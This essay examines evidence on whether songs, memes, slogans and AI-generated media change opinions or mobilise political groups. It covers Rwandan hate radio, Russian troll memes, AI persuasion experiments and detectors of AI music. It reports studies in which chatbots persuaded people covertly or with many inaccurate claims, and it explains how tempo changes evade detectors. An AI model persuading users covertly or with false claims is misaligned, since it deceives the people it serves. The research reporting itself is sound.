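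Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and his party took over the broadcasts. By the election of March 5, the effect had reversed, and radio was helping the Nazis. It then brought them new party members, and later it encouraged ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. The broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had been strong for generations, and they backfired where it had historically been weak.

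This supports part of the sceptics' case, since people responded to propaganda that fitted what they already believed. It also shows that propaganda did more than reflect existing beliefs. Which way radio pushed people depended on who ran it, and the change took weeks.

### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

The best-known estimate of this kind concerns the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which Hutu extremists organized the killing of at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station with close ties to the extremists, called Tutsis cockroaches and told listeners that nobody would be punished for killing them. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared RTLM reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted there. In total, about 77,000 people were prosecuted for organized violence, mostly by militias,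 and about 432,000 for killings and other violent crimes outside those groups.

A rise of one standard deviation in a village's radio coverage was associated with 12 to 13% more participation in the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference. He estimates that the station drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in villages that could hear it and another 16,000 as its influence spread between neighbouring villages, which suggests that listeners recruited others face to face. Doug McAdam found that volunteers for Freedom Summer, though their cause was utterly different, also acted when others they knew were acting.

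The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the station's importance in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He pointed out that the signal did not reach much of the countryside, where people killed anyway, and that many killings came before some of the most inflammatory broadcasts. The convicted perpetrators he interviewed mostly described officials, neighbours and armed groups coming to fetch them, and seldom said that the radio had made them join. He concluded that RTLM set off some violence but mainly "coordinated elites, and bolstered local messages of violence".

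The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An effect of 10% leaves 90% of the participation to other causes, and Yanagizawa-Drott thinks his neighbour effect fits Straus's interviews. He also answers the objection about range by comparing villages that had reception with similar ones that did not. He can't answer the objection about timing, because the prosecution records cover the whole genocide and don't show whether a killing came before or after a broadcast. Reception is also an imperfect measure of listening, since a man without a signal at home could hear RTLM at a bar over the hill, and a man with a signal might own no radio. The 10% is therefore an informed estimate of the station's influence, with a good deal of uncertainty.

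### Separating the music from everything else

None of these studies can isolate the effect of the songs, because a radio signal carries everything that a station broadcasts. RTLM mixed popular music with news, jokes, threats and the names of people to be killed. The comparison stations don't solve the problem, since they differed in their talk as well as their music. To isolate the effect of songs, a researcher would need something like two stations with the same presenters and news but different music.

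In 1960, according to Wang, programmes hosted by disc jockeys took up 54.8% of the airtime on Black radio, religion 23.4%, public service 8.4% and news 6%. The disc jockeys played music, but they also interviewed activists and sometimes slipped details of mass meetings into their talk between records. A listener who registered to vote after an evening of rhythm and blues may have been responding to a brief remark by the disc jockey rather than to the songs.

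Bernini (2020), in *The Voice of Radio in the Battle for Equal Rights*, comes closer to separating the effects of talk and music. He examined race riots in the South between 1964 and 1971, and divided the stations that broadcast only to Black audiences by how much time they gave to news, interviews, religion and public service rather than music, sport and other programming. Only stations in the top third for talk and religion made a riot significantly more likely. Once a riot had begun, both kinds of station were associated with more severe disturbances, about equally.

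This suggests that information mattered more than music in starting riots, though the evidence is not clear-cut. The estimate for the more musical stations was also positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Bernini also counted religious programmes as political content, although Black church services on the radio would have included a lot of singing.

A study from Croatia, *Public events boost nationalist identity*, uses supermarket loyalty cards to follow people who went to hear nationalist music. After the concerts, the share of their grocery spending that went to goods labelled as Croatian rose by 2.7 percentage points, or 13%. Stores that sold more of these goods tended to be in areas that voted for nationalist parties, so buying them is a reasonable sign of national feeling. An earlier version, *Can music concerts boost nationalist identity?*, explains that the researchers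 picked out shoppers who had probably travelled to a concert and looked for a sudden change in their purchases around its date. Concerts by non-nationalist performers had no similar effect.

The fans presumably liked the singer already, yet the concert still seems to have made them more nationalist, at least in what they bought at the supermarket. This is evidence against the idea that songs only express what people already feel. But buying different cheese is a much smaller act than marching, and the effect can't be credited to the songs alone, because the evening also included the crowd and whatever the singer said between songs. Experiments on people who sing or move in unison suggest that the crowd may have mattered a good deal.

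### The judgment on Simon Bikindi

The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda had to consider the influence of songs when it tried Simon Bikindi, one of the country's most popular singers. The radio station RTLM had played his music during the genocide. Prosecutors charged him on six counts and argued that three of his songs had helped to incite the killing.

In December 2008, the judges found that all three songs manipulated Rwandan history to promote Hutu solidarity. They held that Bikindi wrote two of them to spread anti-Tutsi propaganda and encourage ethnic hatred: "Nanga Abahutu" ("I Hate the Hutu"), aimed at Hutus who failed to support their own side, and "Bene Sebahinzi" ("The Descendants of Sebahinzi"). They also accepted that others used his songs in 1994 to urge people to attack Tutsis, and that the broadcasts amplified the genocide.

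They nevertheless did not convict him for the songs. He had composed them before 1994, and the prosecutors had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that he wrote them to bring about killings or had any part in broadcasting them during the genocide. The judges found him guilty of direct and public incitement to commit genocide because, in late June 1994, he travelled in a convoy along a road in western Rwanda, calling on Hutus over a loudspeaker to exterminate the Tutsis. They sentenced him to 15 years in prison and acquitted him on the other five counts. The appeal judges upheld the conviction and the sentence in 2010.

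The finding that the songs amplified the violence rests on testimony from witnesses and experts. It doesn't include an estimate of how many people would have stayed at home without the songs, which a court doesn't need. But the judges did distinguish between the man who wrote a song and the people who decided to broadcast it every day to an audience with machetes. The radio studies also point to this distinction.

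### Existing groups and control of the channel

Cigar workers, Estonian choirs, SA troops and Rwandan militias all met regularly before their songs became famous, and the songs appear to have made them bolder or more confident in one another. There is much less evidence of songs bringing strangers together into new groups. *No Fracking Way* (2015), a study of opposition to gas drilling in the United States, similarly argues that songs, books and films "require intensive and organized efforts to generate activism".

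A song needed a channel to reach those groups, and whoever controlled the channel strongly influenced what the song could do. Highlander was a small channel, and for years it was the main reason anyone in the South outside Charleston learned "We Will Overcome". Movements could also use channels they didn't own. White businessmen owned nearly all the Black radio stations in the South, yet Wang reports that 95% of the NAACP branches that asked their local stations for airtime in 1964 got it. But a channel was not enough without willing listeners, as the Office of War Information discovered.

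Bernini quotes a recollection of a song directly setting off action. The Reverend Erskine Fausch, who worked in Black radio, said that young protesters used to wait in basements with portable radios and all came out at once when he played "All Men Are Made by God". The authorities never worked out how it was done. Organizers had arranged the signal beforehand and the protesters were already waiting, so the song only set the timing. Almost any other record, including a generated song, would have worked just as well.

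## Whether political memes and slogans change opinion or turnout

Memes are easier to study than old radio songs because social media platforms record who posted what and who followed whom. People who talk about "meme warfare", the use of memes to attack opponents or divide a country, usually assume that memes work. They most often cite Russia's campaign around the 2016 American presidential election, which predates today's generative AI.

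### The Internet Research Agency's memes

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as American. Its most famous image shows Satan arm-wrestling Jesus. Satan says that if he wins, Clinton wins, and the caption asks readers to press "like" to help Jesus. The agency paid about a dollar to run it as a Facebook ad in October 2016. According to records later released by members of Congress, Facebook displayed the ad 71 times and 14 people clicked on it. Nearly everyone who has seen the picture therefore saw it in news coverage, as an example of Russian propaganda.

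Much of the agency's material never mentioned a candidate. The agency ran pages under the guise of communities of Texans, Black activists, Christians or veterans, and posted jokes, slogans and pictures about belonging to them, with political messages in between. In October 2016 it used an Instagram account called Woke Blacks to tell followers that they would be "better off without voting AT ALL". The agency seems to have tried to build a sense of shared identity first and exploit it later. People who think movements can now be manufactured expect AI to do the same.

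Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's content over two years. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen it in the eight months before the election. Both figures include people who scrolled past a single post without reading it.

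### Opinions and votes among people who saw the posts

Eady's team studied 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The team collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

In the last month of the campaign, the average feed carried about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The average is misleading because more than half the panel had none in their feeds in a typical week, while about 15 people, or 1% of the panel, accounted for most of the exposure. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

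Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed more since April in their opinions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. They found no meaningful relationship. Their best estimate was that the posts had lowered Trump's vote among the panel by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. This is mainly a test of persuasion, but it also touches on participation because one measure counted people who had preferred Clinton in April and did not vote.

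The posts did not reach people at random, so the study can't establish cause as an experiment could. For nearly all the opinion measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. An effect just under that limit would still matter if it were spread over millions of people, but exposure in this study was not spread that widely.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) had reached a similar result with a later sample in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*. In October and November 2017, they surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They compared 44 people who first interacted with an Internet Research Agency account between the two surveys with 1,106 who had not interacted with one. The two groups did not differ substantially in how their political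 views changed, how they felt about the other party, or which political accounts they followed.

Forty-four people are too few to reveal a modest effect. When Bail and colleagues extended the period to about two years, they had 213 people who had interacted with the Russian accounts and still found no effect, but their only measure was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. People who already followed mostly politicians and commentators from their own side were the most likely to interact with the accounts. Even for those who did, these interactions made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

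### What the null results cannot rule out

Given the two studies, Russian tweets probably did not change the minds of many American voters, but the campaign as a whole may still have had some effect.

Both studies cover only Twitter, and Eady's team did not examine the effects of images and videos, so the best-known null result on meme warfare is mostly not about memes. Renée DiResta and colleagues, who analysed the agency's material for the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2018, counted more likes and comments on Instagram than on Facebook or Twitter. Nobody has followed a panel of Instagram users the way the two teams followed Twitter users.

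The studies also provide little evidence about identification. A strong Republican who already preferred Trump could not switch to him, but Russian posts might have made him feel more a part of a movement, give money or argue with his neighbours. Neither team asked about these things. Bail's team came closest by asking whether people would mind a member of the other party marrying into their family. This measures hostility to opponents, which is one part of collective identity, but not attachment to one's own side.

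Measures of average opinion also miss some kinds of harm. Hundreds of hostile memes might drive one journalist or candidate off a platform without changing anyone's views on tariffs. Some Americans attended rallies that the agency's accounts had called, but a national panel would be unlikely to include any of them. The agency also received an enormous amount of press attention. Eady and colleagues suggest that its largest effect may have been to make Americans doubt their elections by convincing them that it had succeeded. If they are right, reporters and politicians who exaggerated the campaign's influence added to that doubt.

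### Experiments with memes

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who sees a meme. The political scientist Thomas Galipeau did this over a longer period than most, assigning people to see left-wing memes, right-wing memes or neither. Posting in an online forum as crazytoms2000, he reported that neither kind of meme moved people toward the side it favored, but that opinions became more polarized among people who already felt close to a party.

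That last result concerns a subgroup, and subgroup results often fail to replicate. But it fits an online experiment that showed American adults memes about immigration and gun control. Memes moved opinions in their direction when they agreed with the viewer's party, but had little effect when they disagreed with it. If memes have any influence, they probably make partisans surer of what their side thinks. This is still a change of opinion, but it is closer to identification than winning over an opponent would be.

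Memes may also draw attention to an issue. In *Can political internet memes influence information selection of young adults?*, Zerback, Johann and Haas (2026) showed 584 Swiss adolescents political memes, unrelated memes or no memes before a national vote. The political memes were about either a ban on tobacco advertising or a tax called stamp duty. They made the adolescents more interested in the issue and more inclined to think it important, but no more likely to choose to read about it. Unrelated memes had the same effects to a lesser extent, so some of the increase may have come from seeing something funny. The study did not measure persuasion or participation, though the effects it found might lead to either.

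Liking a politician seems to affect how people respond to misleading political statements, whether they see them as memes or as ordinary posts. Aglioti Colombini and Bracciale (2026) compared the two formats in *Memes and political misinformation*. People who felt warmly towards the leader involved found the statements more credible and were more willing to engage with them. The difference between memes and posts was almost the same whatever people felt about the leader.

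The evidence on reach is more favourable to memes. Chang, Chen and colleagues, in *The Meme Is the Message*, analysed 239,526 Instagram images about the American election from April to August 2024. Memes got more likes and comments than other images, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. AI-generated images got fewer, although combining AI with the meme format slightly increased engagement. A detector made by OpenAI classified about 15% of the memes as AI-generated, but it may have missed images from other companies' models.

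Chang and colleagues accounted for accounts' follower counts, but popular accounts could still have gotten more engagement for other reasons, such as a better sense of humour. They argue that a meme spreads when a person matches it to a joke or story that others recognize, and that AI has not taken over that task. Spalexma's song about Charlie Kirk similarly became a hit after other people found a use for it.

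None of these experiments tested whether seeing many memes changes what people believe about the rest of their group, which is how Otpor's fists worked. To test this, an experimenter could show some people a feed full of one side's memes, ask them to guess how many of their neighbours support that side, and then see whether the guess affects what they do.

### AI-written arguments and short slogans

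Studies of AI-written political text have involved far more people than studies of memes, but they have mostly tested arguments rather than slogans. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 persuasive messages on American issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Coherence and staying on topic explained most of the difference between models. A campaign that only wants short messages therefore gains little by paying for the best model, and its opponents can easily produce equally persuasive ones.

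Conversations with an AI model change opinion more than written messages do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In most conditions, participants spent an average of nine minutes discussing an issue with a model that tried to persuade them. Others read a 200-word message written by a model. The message moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 10. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

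The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to use stories or moral appeals. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the conditions designed to maximize persuasion averaged 22 claims per conversation. Nearly a third of those claims were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

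Slogans have little in common with the messages and conversations tested in these experiments. "We say no, no, no to an asylum seekers' centre" contains no checkable claims and takes three seconds to read. If people are persuaded mostly by information, a slogan should have very little effect on a first reading, whoever or whatever wrote it. The 10-point effect of a conversation is not evidence of what AI slogans can do. But the experiments also left out the advantages of slogans. People hear a slogan many times, often from friends or in a crowd, and can repeat it themselves, none of which happens when a participant reads a message once, alone at a computer.

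The nearest thing to a test of brief, repeated exposure is an eight-week experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued in passing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their mind.

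The passing remarks shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, that would have meant a change in support of about 1 percentage point from the remarks and 21 from the conversation. Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it, but 40% of the people in the passing-remarks group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them was only about a sixth as large as that of the open conversation.

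The study tested only whether the chatbot could persuade people who disagreed with it, not how supporters respond to repeatedly seeing their own side's slogan. Its result is discouraging for anyone hoping to convert strangers with brief messages. Velez and colleagues conclude that ordinary survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion, because people outside a study don't have to sit through the argument.

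### Getting supporters to act

Persuading people and getting them to act are quite different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured action directly. They had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI model for about seven minutes, then asked them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

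A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. In the first experiment, people also gave the organization about eight pence more from a bonus payment. Although supplying facts had worked well on opinions, it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by nearly 24.

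The strategy of identity labelling encourages people to see themselves as the kind of person who takes such action. Its effect on signing fell between those of the facts and the mixture, so appealing to identity worked, but not noticeably better than asking people to plan when and how they would sign. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that the strategies that changed opinion more did not raise signing more. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

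The more important result for political movements is that the effects on opinion were largest among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on signing were largest among those who had. Memes and party songs mostly reach people who already agree. This seriously limits their ability to persuade but limits their ability to mobilize much less, since a meme could prompt some sympathizers to act without changing anyone's opinion.

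But these participants had a direct request, a link to click and a financial reason to stay attentive. Signing a petition also takes little effort. A generated slogan provides none of the practical help these participants had, though an organizer could put a sign-up link beneath it.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used generated material more openly in 2026 than in any earlier election. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) reports a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. By early September, the group had identified 164 AI-made ads backed by about $80 million. A month later, the totals had passed 200 ads and $100 million.

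That is about half a million dollars per ad. Most of it presumably paid for airtime, which AI does not make cheaper. The total was only about 1% of the more than $10 billion spent on political advertising over the election cycle.

Candidates used AI to improve their own image and make their opponents look bad, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*. An ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas showed his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis to begin with a nonbinary God. The ad put real remarks by Talarico in an absurd setting and carried a notice 20 seconds in that AI had generated some of the video. An outside group's ad showed a fake Talarico in a dress, singing an AI-generated version of "My Favorite Things" that mocked his support for transgender people, with no notice that AI had made the ad.

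These ads attack or flatter a candidate, and few give supporters anything to sing or wear. They are like ordinary campaign advertising, which usually has small effects. Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) found this in 59 experiments on American political ads, and the effects varied little with the message, sponsor or audience. An AI-made ad might be funnier or nastier than those, but it would have to be very unusual to have more than a small effect.

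The Wesleyan count covers how many ads campaigns made and what they spent, which only partly measures the ads' reach and doesn't show their effect. Brumfiel reported in September that the effect on turnout was unclear. A campaign could test this, because American states record who voted, though not for whom. It could show a generated ad to a random half of its known supporters and check whether they voted at a higher rate than the other half.

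## Whether audiences notice or care that a machine made it

Only one of the two AI-made ads against James Talarico carried a disclosure that AI had helped make it. The lack of a disclosure on the other matters only if viewers could not tell that AI was used and would have responded differently had they known. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly with nonpolitical music and pictures.

### Telling generated music from human music

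Journalists often report that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. The figure comes from a survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked which were fully AI-generated. All three were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). AI software generated two of them, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Wendel reports that 97% of respondents failed.

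However, The Verge Today points out that respondents failed if they got even one track wrong. Someone guessing at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of respondents did. Either most of them were reluctant to call anything AI, or something in the clips misled them. Three clips from one genre aren't enough to tell which.

Listeners can be wrong about whether a machine composed a piece of music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 80% of people who heard two calm pieces without labels thought the human piece was by AI, and 77% thought the AI piece was by a human. Of those who preferred the AI piece, 94% thought a person had composed it.

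*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful test, which paired AI songs shared on a Reddit forum for Suno with songs that independent artists had released before Suno existed. Each of 308 listeners heard four pairs. When the pairs were random, listeners who picked one song as AI-generated were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs closely resembled each other, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics.

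These rates leave out the 43% of answers in which people said both songs were AI, neither was, or they couldn't decide. With those included, only about a third of answers identified the right song. Experienced players and people who already knew about AI music did better. Having a similar song to compare also helped, but someone scrolling through TikTok hears one song at a time.

The AI songs in that test dated from February 2025 or earlier, and Scientific American noted that Suno had a more advanced model by the time the results came out. Later studies are no more encouraging about listeners' ability to recognize AI music. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) found that the guesses of 71 musically trained listeners were only very weakly related to who had composed the melodies they heard. *Melody or Machine* (2025) reports that songs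 from several generators beat human ones in blind votes on which of two songs sounded more realistic.

A recording therefore gives most listeners little evidence of whether a machine made it. The better clues lie outside the recording, such as an implausibly large output like Spalexma's, but few people look for them. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, although Wendel found at least one such track in most new subscribers' playlists.

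### Automatic detectors

Software identifies generated songs much better than people do, as long as nobody has altered the audio. Most generators expand a compressed version of a song into full sound, and this step leaves faint peaks of energy at frequencies that depend on the model's design. Detectors can learn to find these peaks. Deezer claims 99.8% accuracy for its own system, according to ForkLog.

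*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on unaltered songs, altered songs, and human music from before 2010 that was not in their training data. The results depended heavily on the test conditions.

| Detector | Accuracy on unaltered audio | AI tracks missed after MP3 compression | AI tracks missed after a pitch or tempo change | Unfamiliar human tracks correctly identified |
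|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 97.6% | 12.3% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| AST, a neural network | 99.5–99.8% | 24.9% | 4.2% | 79.8% |
| ConvNeXt, a neural network | 99.5–99.8% | 0.2% | 17.0% | under 60% |

Compression hardly affected ConvNeXt, but it misclassified more than 40% of the unfamiliar human songs as AI. Ircam Amplify, a commercial detector, missed 29% of unaltered AI tracks and 64% of those converted to MP3.

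Anyone can change a song's speed with free software, and TikTok users often do so without trying to hide anything. Playing a song 10% faster multiplies every frequency by 1.1, which moves the peaks away from the frequencies the detector checks. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) found a partial remedy in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every frequency by 1.1 shifts the whole pattern of peaks by log 1.1 without changing its shape, so the detector slides a template along the scale until it fits.

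The new detector scored 0.986 on Suno songs at altered speeds, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The older method scored 0.675. But the new detector scored only 0.279 when the pitch changed and the length stayed the same. The detector also needs retraining for each new generator.

In politics, wrongly flagging a human-made song as AI may matter as much as missing a generated one. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false accusation can do a musician irreparable harm, and they want a person to review the evidence before a platform acts. A protest singer whose song a platform wrongly flagged would have to prove it was genuine, probably while opponents repeated the accusation.

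Makers' declarations are not reliable. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reports that submitters declared about a third of AI-generated or AI-assisted tracks to be human-made.

### Average memes and the best memes

Generated work that passes for human is of little use if it is dull. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared memes made by people, by AI and by both together. Volunteers received popular meme pictures and had up to five minutes to think of captions about work, food or sports. Some worked alone, and others could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that also wrote captions by itself. Another 98 people then rated samples from 150 memes of each kind.

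On average, the raters found memes made by the AI alone funnier and more creative than those made by people with or without its help. They were also more willing to share the AI's memes than those of people working alone. The advantage came mainly from memes about work. Volunteers who consulted the AI had more ideas than those who worked alone, but their memes were no better.

But people working alone made most of the four funniest memes, and people working with GPT-4o made half of the four most shareable. Four memes are too few to prove much, and today's models may be funnier.

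The pattern would still be important if it held up, because a few memes get most of the sharing. Suppose AI memes average 5.3 on some scale of quality with a standard deviation of 1, while human memes average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. If quality follows a bell curve and a meme needs an 8 to take off, about 10.5 in every thousand human memes would succeed, compared with 3.5 in every thousand AI memes, even though the human memes would be worse on average.

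These numbers are invented. A campaign could make up the difference by generating more than three times as many memes. As with songs, someone would still have to pick out the good ones, and the experiment suggests that people can help with that.

### What a label changes

In a label experiment, everyone hears or sees the same work, and the researchers vary only what they say about its origin. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played instrumental AI tracks to 178 people. They told one group that AI had composed the tracks and another that the tracks came from film soundtracks. Liking averaged 2.88 out of 5 in the first group and 3.18 in the second. The second group also reported stronger emotions, at 29 out of 100 compared with 23.

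When the researchers controlled for listeners' attitudes to AI, personalities and musical habits, the effect on liking was no longer statistically significant, though the best estimate was still 0.21 points. The same analysis put the gap between Suno's tracks and those of a rival model at 0.59 points, so which model made the music mattered more than whether listeners knew a machine had made it.

A third group, asked to guess whether each track came from a person or from AI, liked the music no more than people who knew it was AI. Merely suspecting that a song is AI-generated may make people like it slightly less. Alternatively, the "film soundtrack" description may have made the music seem unusually appealing.

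The effect of an AI label seems to depend on the genre. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes an experiment in which crediting AI made people like classical excerpts less, but did not consistently do so for electronic ones. Stammer and colleagues also cite evidence of bias among Irish folk musicians, who strongly value tradition. A movement that sings hymns may therefore lose more by admitting that it used AI than one whose supporters dance to hardcore, as many fans of the Dutch anti-asylum song did.

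Labels also affect what people find in a work. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) asked people about the stories they imagined while listening to instrumental music. People imagined fewer and less engaging stories when the same music was credited to AI, whether or not AI had made it. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025), which pools the results of many experiments, similarly found that an AI label had small effects on viewers' perceptions and emotions and a moderate effect on the meaning they found. An AI label may therefore weaken a generated anthem, which needs to mean something to the people who sing it.

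Attitudes toward AI in music may also be growing more negative. Wendel reports that the share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. Experiments from 2024 or 2025 could therefore understate how much an AI label would matter now.

The experiments closest to politics used text. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, even when it was true, but labelling it false had about three times the effect. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy that were labelled as the work of an AI model, labelled as the work of a human expert, or left unlabelled. The labels made no significant difference to how much the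 arguments changed people's opinions or whether people intended to share them.

These results are compatible because readers usually have to take a headline on trust but can weigh an argument for themselves. Neither result is much help in understanding political songs, because someone deciding whether to join in a chorus is not checking a fact or weighing an argument. None of the label experiments described here used a political song or had anyone sing.

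### Sincerity and effort

One theory is that songs bind people together because someone sacrificed something to make them. *Moral echoes*, a paper on morality and music, attributes much of music's emotional effect to empathy and says listeners can share the intentions and feelings of the people who wrote or performed it. A song generator has no cause and has risked nothing for one, although the person who wrote the prompt may have taken such a risk.

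The effort of making a song is also evidence of its maker's commitment. Suppose a committed supporter has a 10% chance of writing and recording a song, and an opportunist only a 1% chance, because doing so takes a lot of work. Hearing a song then raises the odds that its maker is committed tenfold. If a song takes a minute to generate, the chances might be 50% and 40%, and hearing one multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

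Two famous songs fit this account. "We Shall Overcome" came from a striker, and the Nazi anthem came from a man the party treated as a martyr.

The rival account is that the commitment lies in the people who sing. A person who sings in front of armed police is much more likely to be committed than one who stays quiet, whoever wrote the song. Most people who sang "We Shall Overcome" had probably never heard of the striker who reworked it, and the *One Piece* flag came from a commercial comic, but singing the song or flying the flag could still be risky.

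The way people have used openly artificial material mostly supports the rival account. Indian campaigns used soft fakes, and protesters in London dressed up as Amelia, though no one could have thought her creators had suffered for the cause. *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (Pons, Zukowski and colleagues, 2025) mentions absurd, meme-driven AI songs that drew millions of views on YouTube. Many people therefore clearly enjoy music that nobody could call heartfelt.

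People can use or enjoy something without feeling bound by it. A soft fake requires nothing of its viewers, and the London protesters already belonged to a group. The maker of the Dutch song was open about using AI, but he also presented himself as a traumatized veteran who had written the words himself, so listeners who wanted a sincere author had one. The people behind Danny Bones invented an angry young man to front their songs, which suggests they expected listeners to care who was singing.

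An experimenter could test the two accounts by teaching the same song to many small groups of supporters. Some groups would be told that a jailed member wrote it, and others that an AI model did. Within each set, half the groups would sing the song together and half would listen to a recording. Everyone would then decide how much of their own money to give to the cause. If the commitment comes from the singers, singing should raise donations regardless of who people believe wrote the song.

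Both accounts may be right about different stages of a song's spread. The first people to hear a new anthem have no crowd of singers to judge it by, so the maker's sincerity may influence whether they take it up. Once thousands of people sing it at some risk to themselves, its origin probably matters much less. Amelia got past the early stage because she was funny and already had a story. A solemn generated anthem with no known author would lack both advantages and would need another way to attract its first singers.

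## Whether a personalized anthem can bind a group

A campaign that needs people to start singing a new anthem might win them over by writing each of them a different song. A music generator can put a listener's town, job and landlord into the verses, use a style they already like, and do the same for ten thousand other people. Each listener might prefer their own song to any single song the campaign could have released, but nobody else would know the words. People can use an anthem to recognize each other and judge how many others are committed only because they all have the same one and know that they do.

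### Why it matters who else has heard a song

Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, explains public ceremonies as a way of solving coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if enough others do. For example, people might be willing to join a protest only if the crowd were too big for the police to arrest. For a message to bring them together, it has to be common knowledge, which means that each person receives it, knows that the others received it, knows that the others know this too, and so on.

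In his simplest example, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when an acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. If both hear the shout but can't see each other, both may stay on the bus. If they make eye contact as they hear it, they get off.

People who receive tailored messages are like the colleagues who can't see each other. During the 1996 Republican primaries, callers working for Bob Dole's campaign phoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack the tax plan of his rival Steve Forbes. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television ads. But as Chwe points out, someone watching an ad knows that others are watching too, while someone who gets a phone call has little idea whether anyone else got one.

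Governments can use the same gap in knowledge to prevent protest. Egyptians rioted in 1977 when Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of bread, which the state had long held constant. Officials later gradually shrank the loaves instead, and people who noticed couldn't tell how many others had. By the same reasoning, personalized propaganda may be better at keeping discontented people apart than at bringing them together.

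People can have common knowledge without being in the same room. Chwe borrows an example from Benedict Anderson's work on how nations form, in which someone reading a morning newspaper knows that thousands of strangers are reading the same pages. A hit song can work the same way for someone listening alone on headphones, because they know it is a hit. Ten thousand personalized songs would have roughly one listener each, however good they were.

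*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports a direct test of the central claim. People chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a possibly larger one, which they received only if the partner also chose to work together. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told both or when each found out separately. The experiment involved pairs and small risks, so it is only indirect evidence about marches.

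### Ten people deciding whether to march

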